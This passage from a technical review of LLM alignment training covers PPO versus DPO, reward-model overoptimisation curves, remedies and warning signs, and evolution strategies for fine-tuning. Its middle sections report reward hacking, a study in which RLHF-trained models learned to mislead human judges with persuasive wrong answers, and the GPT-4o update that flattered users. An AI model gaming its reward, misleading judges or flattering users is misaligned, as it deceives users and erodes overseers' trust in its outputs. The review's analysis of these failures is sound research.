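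The same experiments help explain why earlier comparisons favoured DPO, because they show that PPO performs badly with poor settings. With a batch size of 64 and no other adjustments, PPO reduced the share of introductory programming problems that the model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. With normalised advantages, larger batches and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one, PPO raised it to 44.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On conversation, DPO beat their poorly performing PPO runs but did not beat RLOO, which is easier to set up.

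*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online and offline training at equal distances from the reference policy. Online algorithms generally reached much higher peak performance. They also tend to use more computation, for sampling and for the extra reward model, so the comparison was not at equal computation.

#### Why it might

In theory, training a reward model first shouldn't improve the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that direct and two-stage training produce the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios and both optimisations are perfect. This holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover. A reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, and the responses that the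 policy samples for itself add none either.

To find out why this equality fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise, using DPO's update rule for both kinds of training to remove the difference between PPO and DPO as optimisers. They found evidence that several explanations are incomplete, including better regularisation towards the reference policy and a wider range of data for the reward model.

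The best-supported explanation for the advantage of two-stage training over DPO is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The rule for recognising a good summary may be simple enough to learn from a limited number of comparisons, even if the rule for writing one is not. Two-stage training learns the simple rule first and then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple rule, whereas DPO has to learn the complicated rule directly from the same comparisons. The reward model and the policy were equally large, so "simple" describes what the network has to learn, not its size. If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing one.

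#### The case for direct methods

Defenders of direct methods mostly accept that fixed data are a handicap, but argue that fresh data can remove much of it. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) argues that the choice between online and offline training matters more than the choice between reinforcement and supervised learning. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) uses direct methods because they are easier to tune and need less computation, and collects new comparisons in rounds. Xu and colleagues' dialogue results give some support to the case for fresh data, since iterative DPO closed more than half of the score gap between DPO and PPO.

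Theorists are also still trying to fix the offline version. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) is one attempt. DPO's simplicity makes it attractive in fields without an established reinforcement-learning set-up, such as handwriting generation, where Kuwata used it.

The leading reasoning models instead rely on reinforcement learning. Lambert describes their core training step in 2025 as either a large reinforcement-learning run or fine-tuning on the output of a model that has already been through one. These runs mostly reward answers that a program can check, so they are good evidence for learning from fresh attempts but little evidence on whether it is worth fitting a reward model to human comparisons.

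## When the learned reward is wrong: detecting and limiting the damage

A learned reward is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, whether it is a separate model or implicit in the policy, as with DPO. It scores some behaviour too high and some too low. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly only because the learned reward overestimates it. The errors therefore don't cancel out, as they largely would if they had no influence on what the policy does.

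Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. Responses that score 2 then have an average quality of 1 and an average error of 1. Choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality, but on average by only half the increase in score.

Errors of this kind slow progress without reversing it. Errors are worse when the policy moves to behaviour on which nobody has collected comparisons. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. The reward model may then give a higher score to any longer answer. A policy trained on it will start to pad its answers to 1,000 words, and the score will keep rising. The endless rallies in Pong were an example of this problem. Accuracy on held-out comparisons gives little warning of it.

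### The curve of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy is trained on a learned one. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

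The gold score rose at first and later fell. For policies trained with PPO, the curve that fitted best was

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before this training and the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ how soon the reward model's errors cancel the gain. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve runs as follows:

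| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The peak is where the slope, $a - b - b \log d$, is zero, so $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its position is very sensitive to $b$. Halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 403 and raises its height from 1.36 to 5.0. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed.

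Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. The KL divergence was $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the curve was $d(a - bd)$. They chose this formula for the curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

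### What later work adds

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same rise and fall across model sizes and in training methods other than PPO, including DPO.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing among responses whose quality follows a normal distribution. A KL budget of $K$ allows roughly a choice of the best among $e^K$ responses, which is about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above average. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

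$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

If this is right, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons would justify adding only about 4.6 to the budget.

The experiments testing the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and trained no policy, so they don't support using the rule to set a number for PPO.

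Both experiments used a model as the judge. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead used ratings from several people for each text, such as a summary or translation. They estimated two numbers, $A$ and $B$, from a small rated sample and forecast the gain in human-rated quality as $Ad + Bd^2$. $A$ measures how closely the learned score follows the human ratings, and a negative $B$ means the gain soon begins to level off. The formula has the same form as Gao's curve for best-of-n.

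The forecasts were more accurate on unseen items than forecasts from $A$ alone, so two rewards that agree equally well with people on average can still differ in how much their optimisation helps. But Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.1, and just picking the better of two responses gives a divergence of 0.19. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain measured by another reward model was about half the gain from the idealised calculation. The method can help a developer decide whether a reward is worth optimising at all, but can't predict where a long run will peak.

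### Thin data and pessimism

More comparisons do not correct the learned reward if they leave out the behaviour it gets wrong. Suppose people have compared response A with response B 10,000 times, and A won 73% of the time. A's learned reward is then 1.00 above B's, give or take 0.05. People have compared response C only once, with B, and C won. Because C has never lost, the Bradley-Terry fit gives it the highest reward the software allows, say 5, however many times people compare A with B. A policy that maximises the learned reward will always choose C. Yet C would have won its single comparison 27% of the time even if it were really 1 point worse than B.

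Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this is a general problem. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With more comparisons, the usual fit gets steadily closer to the true weights in the directions that the comparisons cover. But they construct a case with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less true reward on average than the best policy, however many comparisons there are.

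Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm, which considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the comparisons and judges each policy by the set under which it does worst. In the example, A's lowest plausible reward is 0.95. C's is about −3, because even with a reward that low it would win one comparison in 21. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses A. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action case, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

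The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the behaviour of a good policy. If C is the best response, the pessimistic method will not select it until someone collects more comparisons that include it. The exact calculation is also impractical for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near familiar responses. It is a good substitute only if the comparisons came from something like the reference policy, because the penalty measures distance from that policy and not from the comparisons.

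### When the judges are wrong

So far we have treated the judge as right by definition and attributed every error to the reward model. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a reward model that reproduces their judgments perfectly passes those mistakes on to the policy.

Length bias can come from the reward model or from the human judgements. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, which is an error of the reward model. But people in a hurry may also approve a long answer because it looks thorough. Asking people to compare the long answers with shorter ones separates the two cases. If they prefer the short ones, new comparisons will correct the reward model. If they prefer the long ones but change their minds after checking the content, the human judgements are at fault.

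#### Answers that persuade without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. Paid judges then had three minutes to assess each answer or ten to assess each program, without knowing which model had written it.

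| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that still passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

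The result is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The human judgments still show that a policy trained on a bad reward can fool careful people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a policy.

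#### Flattery in GPT-4o

There is better evidence that a judge's weakness can reach a finished product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

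OpenAI released the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to set against these results. It later called the release the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, as the new reward did. OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

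### Remedies, and where they failed

#### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare samples of the policy's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, and training a new reward model for each, should add $b\,d \log k$ to the true reward. At the peak of the example curve, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24. The calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first.

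*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models, again with a larger model as the judge. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the true reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation always remained.

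Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest, probably partly because the last reward model then had four times as much data. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model.

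Fresh comparisons cannot correct a fault that the judges share, such as a liking for flattery.

#### The KL penalty and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping the run earlier would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

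Stopping training in time still helps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output that uses no reference policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training with the bonus overoptimised quickly at learning rates above $10^{-7}$, while training with the KL penalty was stable at $10^{-6}$. Tightening PPO's clipping, which limits only individual updates, did not make up for the missing penalty.

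Early stopping requires someone to notice that the true reward has peaked. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write stories and another to plan research experiments, with a stronger language model standing in for the human expert. Training on a weaker model's scores began to do harm within a few hundred steps, but the exact point varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so stopping after a fixed number of steps is unreliable. Instead, they had the expert score the policy at regular intervals and kept the last version before the scores fell. Early stopping doesn't improve the reward itself, and the versions they kept achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on experiment plans, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores.

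#### Ensembles and constraints

A pessimistic way to use an ensemble is to train the policy on the lowest of several reward models' scores. Wolf and colleagues tried this with the reward models from successive rounds. By the fourth round, using the lowest score from models with 160 million parameters gave results close to those from pooling all the comparisons. With 70 million parameters, it did clearly worse. Averaging the smaller models' scores brought no significant gain over using the newest model alone. An ensemble also requires running several models for every response, and it can't correct errors that they share.

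Constrained optimisation puts a limit on how far training may push a reward. A developer might, for example, stop rewarding length beyond 300 words. Ye and Benton mention constraints as a way to make training more robust, but do not test them. Choosing the limit is difficult because, like early stopping, it requires some measurement of true quality.

#### Richer feedback

A comparison carries little information about why one response is better. In Ye and Benton's most successful method, the expert wrote a full assessment of each response, and the reward model learned to reproduce both the expert's reasoning and the score. On stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and the full improvement with three times fewer. On experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer.

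When the reward model was trained on the same amount of story data, but only on the expert's numerical scores, overoptimisation occurred within 200 steps in every round. Adding written feedback to the reward model's instructions avoided retraining, but achieved at most about 35% on either task and did no better than the original instructions on experiment plans. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they compared written feedback with scores, not with pairwise comparisons. Human experts may also write less consistent assessments than a language model does.

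### Signs to watch during a run

The learned reward alone can't reveal overoptimisation, because it usually keeps rising. Each check below sets it beside something else:

| What happens | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The learned reward rises, but people no longer prefer the newer policy's responses | The reward model is wrong about the new behaviour |
| People's approval rises, but accuracy on questions with known answers does not | The judges are approving persuasive errors |
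| Reward models trained on different samples of the data disagree more and more | The policy has left the behaviour that the comparisons cover |
| Responses grow much longer, or switch language partway through | The policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward |
| Almost every response gets close to the highest possible score | The reward model can no longer tell good responses from bad ones |

In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700 as responses became extremely long and began to switch languages. A developer can check for both problems automatically with very little compute.

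A less obvious sign is a falling correlation between the reward model's scores and the judge's scores for responses to the same prompt. Ye and Benton found that this correlation fell during training, and that it fell faster with rewards that were easier to exploit. The judge's scores sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive. Averages can also hide the problem, because errors among the highest-scoring responses have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of learned rewards with the true one, and found that the gap between them widened again at large KL divergences.

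The KL divergence has no universal danger level. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a divergence that accompanied severe overoptimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The divergence is more useful for deciding when to have the judge check the policy again. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert assessments to see whether the policy was still improving, and found that they needed about 1,000 to measure the correlation cleanly.

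## Evolution strategies: optimising the same reward without gradients

All the training methods described so far differentiate the policy, whereas an evolution strategy only has to run the policy and score the result. It can use the same reward model, with the same errors, and differs only in how it improves the policy's score.

### One iteration

1. The program draws $N$ lists of random numbers, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_N$, from a standard normal distribution, with one number per parameter. It then builds $N$ variants of the policy with parameters $\theta + \delta\varepsilon_i$, where $\delta$ sets the size of the noise.
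2. Each variant does the task. A robot controller makes a few attempts, and a language model answers a batch of prompts.
3. The reward model scores the results, and their average is the variant's score, $R_i$.
4. The program normalises the scores. The usual way is to subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation, which gives $Z_i$. Some versions use ranks instead.
5. The parameters move by the weighted average of the noise, with step size $\alpha$:

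$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

The program then discards the variants and draws new noise around the new parameters.

Suppose four variants score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their weights are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, the same as the advantages that GRPO gives to four responses with those scores. ES applies each weight to a complete set of parameters rather than to a response. If the noise added to one parameter was 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.8 in the four variants, that parameter rises by $0.35\alpha$. The two worst variants also affect the update, because their negative weights push the parameter away from its values in those variants.

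Normalising also removes the arbitrary constant and scale of a learned reward, provided that all variants answer the same prompts. But it can harm training when the population is tiny. With two variants, the weights are always 1 and −1, even if the scores are almost equal. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with two variants and right-or-wrong rewards could fail with normalisation and succeed without it.

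### In what sense it is gradient-free

ES maximises the average reward of a cloud of policies centred on $\theta$. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives this objective for language models:

$$J_\delta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[R(\theta + \delta\varepsilon)\big]$$

The derivation of its gradient, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, set out in full, uses the same step as the policy gradient. Let $x = \theta + \delta\varepsilon$ be the parameters of a variant, and $p_\theta(x)$ the probability density of drawing them. As with trajectories, the derivative applies only to the density:

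$$\nabla_\theta J_\delta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

For a normal distribution, $\log p_\theta(x)$ is $-\lVert x - \theta \rVert^2 / 2\delta^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient is $(x - \theta)/\delta^2$, which equals $\varepsilon/\delta$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta J_\delta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta + \delta\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big].$$

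Averaging over $N$ variants instead of all possible ones gives the ES update. The subtracted mean score acts as a baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes the length of the step.

ES is gradient-free because it never differentiates the policy, the environment or the reward model. On average, its updates still follow the gradient of the smoothed objective $J_\delta$, which differs from the gradient of the reward at $\theta$. The smoothed objective has a gradient even where the reward is discontinuous. It also favours parameters surrounded by others that score well, so a broad plateau can have a higher smoothed value than a narrow peak with a slightly higher reward.

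Genetic algorithms have no such link to a gradient. They keep the best variants, change them at random (mutation), often combine parts of several, and repeat. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a genetic algorithm might keep only the last variant and lose any information about which changes made the others worse. It makes progress only if some variant improves on what it already has. The first evolution strategy, published by Ingo Rechenberg in 1965, worked similarly, comparing one parent with one offspring and keeping the better. Selection and mutation have the advantage of also working on a program of if-then rules, where adding normally distributed noise to an instruction makes no sense.

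### The two-action problem again

In the earlier example, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0. The smooth policy takes action 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, which has a slope of 0.25 at $\theta = 0$. A variant at $\theta = 0.1$ has an expected reward of 0.525, and one at $\theta = -0.1$ has 0.475. Dividing the difference in reward by the distance between the variants gives $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$, so ES recovers the slope without differentiation.

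This calculation uses the expected rewards, and estimating them takes many actions. If each variant acts only once, the estimate is 5, 0 or −5. It still averages 0.25, but reaching a given precision takes about 400 times as many actions as with the policy gradient. Larger perturbations reduce the number of actions. With variants at 1 and −1, it is only about three times as many as with the policy gradient, although the estimate then averages 0.23, which is slightly too low.

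ES gains most with the threshold policy, which takes action 1 whenever $\theta$ is above 0. The smoothed reward is the probability that a variant lands above the threshold, and it has a slope:

| $\theta$ | Slope without smoothing | Slope with noise of 0.1 | Slope with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 3.99 | 0.80 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.78 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.000015 | 0.48 |

At $\theta = -0.1$, where gradient ascent was stuck, noise of 0.1 puts about one variant in six above the threshold, and the update moves $\theta$ towards the threshold. At $\theta = -0.5$, the same noise puts only about one variant in 3.5 million above it. The others all score 0, so the program has no differences in score to compare. Noise of 0.5 solves the problem here, but in a network with many parameters, noise that large may ruin every variant.

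### Why billions of parameters seemed too many

A random change to a model with 7 billion parameters points almost entirely in directions unrelated to the gradient. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that when ES averages 30 variants of such a model, an update moves the parameters about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit along the gradient. Earlier researchers had used far larger populations on far smaller networks, including up to 1,440 variants in a 2017 project on games and simulated robots.

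One answer is that few directions matter in a pretrained model. If the reward hardly changes in most directions, a long random movement does little damage. Dailey and colleagues make this precise by treating the reward near $\theta$ as a slope plus a downward curve. The expected loss from the irrelevant movement is then

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\, \text{tr}(Q),$$

where $\text{tr}(Q)$ is the curvature added up over all directions. What matters is this total and not the number of parameters as such. Doubling the population halves the loss but leaves the expected movement along the gradient unchanged, so extra variants stop helping once the loss is small. In measurements on a Sudoku task, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30 variants.

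Dailey and colleagues used ES to fine-tune Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, on small Sudokus and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. At first many variants beat the parent. Partway through training, nearly all of them were worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. ES therefore doesn't depend on improvements being so common around a pretrained model that a few of the 30 variants will find one.

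This happens because random vectors with billions of entries all have almost the same length. The curvature therefore lowers every variant's score by about the same amount, and subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss, leaving the differences that show which directions are better. When the researchers tested the same 300 directions with small and large noise, the scores at the two sizes were mostly positively correlated, even where the large noise made every variant worse than the parent.

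Moving a short way towards only the best of the 30 variants also improved the model, but clearly less than the weighted average did. When the noise was reduced to a tenth or a quarter of its usual size, more variants beat the parent, but training was slower because small irregularities in the reward hid the differences between directions. The same paradox appeared in a 60,000-parameter image classifier trained from random parameters, so it doesn't depend on pretraining.

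Another approach is to search over fewer parameters. The three designs below differ mainly in whether they do this and in how they generate the noise.

### Full-parameter ES with 30 variants

The simplest design, introduced for language models in 2025, adds independent noise to every parameter. It has no critic, clipping or reference policy. Dailey and colleagues analysed this design, with 30 variants, noise of 0.001 and a step size of 0.0005.

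In these runs, each variant generated its most probable token at every step, which rules out policy gradients. ES still works because variants with different parameters may generate different responses.

Each machine can send the others a seed and a score instead of billions of noise values. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so the others can rebuild the noise.

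In the main experiments, every variant answered all 800 training problems before each update, for a total of 24,000 responses per update and 12 million over 500 updates. Dailey and colleagues chose such a large batch to make the paradox easier to see.

### ESSA: searching a few thousand numbers

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search to about 1,800 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method starts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Brief supervised fine-tuning trains these thin matrices on example answers.

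A singular value decomposition then splits each thin matrix into directions and singular values, which set how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. ESSA freezes the directions and evolves only the singular values. With 28 layers, four adapted matrices per layer, two thin matrices for each adapted matrix and eight singular values per thin matrix, ESSA evolves $28 \times 4 \times 2 \times 8 = 1{,}792$ values.

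Such a small space makes it possible to use covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), a method that learns what kind of noise to add. It draws variants from

$$\mathcal{N}(m,\ \delta^2 C),$$

where $m$ is the current centre of the search, $\delta$ the overall step size and $C$ a matrix that describes the shape of the cloud. CMA-ES ranks the variants, moves $m$ towards the better ones and adjusts $\delta$ and $C$ to suit. If variants do well when two particular numbers rise together, $C$ stretches the cloud in that direction, and later variants explore it more. For 1,792 numbers, $C$ has about 1.6 million distinct entries. For 7 billion it would have more than $10^{19}$, which no computer could store.

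The experiments suggest that the small search space matters more than the learned shape. Korotyshova and colleagues ran several gradient-free methods on the same singular values, with equal numbers of responses:

| Method | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| CMA-ES | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Plain ES, with the same noise in every direction | 89.3% | 73.6% |
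| Random search | 84.2% | 63.6% |

Plain ES ended with higher scores than CMA-ES on both tests. The researchers kept CMA-ES because it improved faster at the start and didn't need its step size tuned for each task. Using directions from fine-tuning instead of random ones made only a small difference. In a separate test on GSM8K, random directions raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.3%, and directions from fine-tuning raised it to 83.8%.

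Most experiments with these designs reward answers that a program can check. ESSA also uses two learned reward models, one for general helpfulness and one for safety and helpfulness. In the helpfulness run, the learned reward rose and responses grew 19% longer, which could be an early sign of length bias, though the increase is moderate.

### EGGROLL: cheap noise for very large populations

Adding separate noise to every parameter of every variant makes poor use of a graphics processor. When many prompts go through one model, the processor fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for all of them. If every prompt has its own variant, the processor must fetch a separate set of weights for each prompt, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

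EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, avoids this by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\, A B^\top$$

With rank $r = 1$, $A$ and $B$ are single columns. The noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. If $W$ is the weight matrix and $u$ the input to the layer, the variant computes

$$(W + \delta E)\,u = Wu + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{r}}\, A\,(B^\top u).$$

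All variants share the compute-heavy multiplication by $W$, and each adds its own correction, which takes little compute. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation, and trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than plain ES at large population sizes. Unlike ESSA, it doesn't confine the search to a small space, because the average of simple noise over thousands of variants can change a weight matrix in any direction.

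#### A network made only of integers

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model whose weights are integers from −127 to 127. The model has no activation functions, the nonlinear functions that normally let a network compute more than a weighted sum. Instead, its nonlinearity comes from eight-bit arithmetic, which clips numbers that are too large. EGGROLL trained the model without the unrounded weights that straight-through estimation requires, and every number stayed an integer throughout.

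The variants come in pairs, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. The program records only which of the two predicted the text better, as 1 or −1, or 0 for a tie. For each weight, it multiplies these results by the noise and adds them up. If the total is large enough, the weight moves up or down by 1. Otherwise it stays the same.

With 1,048,576 variants, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on equal batches of data, reached 3.58. But EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which developers don't normally use for Transformers. The experiment shows that a network without usable gradients can learn language from scratch. A population of two did far worse, so a population large enough for fine-tuning can be too small for training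 from scratch.

#### Does low-rank noise point the right way?

The derivation above assumes normally distributed noise, but the product of two random columns doesn't follow a normal distribution. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that EGGROLL's average update is therefore a distorted version of the smoothed gradient and need not be the gradient of any objective. They construct a reward with a maximum that rank-one EGGROLL moves away from and rank-two EGGROLL moves towards.

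The distortion matters less in practice. It vanishes if the reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, and otherwise shrinks with smaller noise or higher rank. Low-rank noise also makes the estimate less precise, but at a width of 4,096, rank one adds only 0.098% to the variance. In tests on language models, rank eight had no reproducible advantage over rank one and took 12% to 25% longer per iteration. Raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100%, so the size of the noise is a better setting to tune first in EGGROLL than the rank.

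Kaya and Hashemi also propose LOO-ROLL, a version without pairs. It compares each variant with the average of the others, as RLOO does with responses, so each direction takes one evaluation instead of two. For the same number of evaluations, this halves the squared error of the estimated gradient. However, the more precise estimate hardly improved the trained models, and in 13 of 14 settings the two methods showed no clear difference after equal numbers of evaluations.

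LOO-ROLL did better when it used the savings for more updates. In the same amount of time, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K from 65.9% to 80.0%. This fits the finding that extra variants stop helping beyond a certain point.

### What ES saves and what it spends

ES needs no backward pass, so it stores no gradients and, except in a few versions that add an optimiser, no optimiser state. Under the earlier memory assumptions, a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size take about 28 gigabytes, compared with 140 for RLOO. The policy can also run at low precision during training. With ESSA, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 84.5% to 83.4% when its weights went from 16 bits to 4. With 4-bit weights, a 72-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU. ES also avoids the mismatch between generation and training that can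 ruin a policy-gradient run, because the behaviour it scores comes directly from the program that generates the text.

Korotyshova and colleagues timed one training step of ESSA and one of GRPO, which was also restricted to LoRA's thin matrices. Both used the 32-billion-parameter model and 128 processors:

| | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| Writing them | 189 s | 188 s |
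| Scoring them | 1 s | 2 s |
| Computing old and reference probabilities | – | 46 s |
| Running the policy forwards and backwards | – | 60 s |
| Exchanging gradients | – | 31 s |
| Building variants and updating the search | 13 s | – |
| Waiting and other overhead | 33 s | 35 s |
| Total | 236 s | 361 s |

ESSA generated eight times as many responses as GRPO in the same time, partly because GRPO's batch was too small to keep 128 processors busy. The researchers did not try larger batches for GRPO, so the table shows its performance in this set-up, which may not be its best.

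The drawback of ES is that it can use many more scored responses than gradient-based methods. To train a model to follow precise instructions, ESSA used 1,764,000 responses and GRPO used 122,880. On GSM8K, ESSA used 489,600 and GRPO used 184,320 in one comparison, but the totals were nearly equal in another. These are totals for whole runs, not the numbers needed to reach the same accuracy.

ES tends to need more scored responses partly because it averages away much of the detail in the scores. In the timed step, ESSA reduced 32,768 scores to 128, one for each variant, whereas GRPO gave each of its 4,096 responses its own advantage. Scoring took about a second because a simple rule checked the mathematics. A large reward model would have to process every response, and Korotyshova and colleagues warn that this could cancel out the time ESSA saves.

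## Searching with comparisons alone

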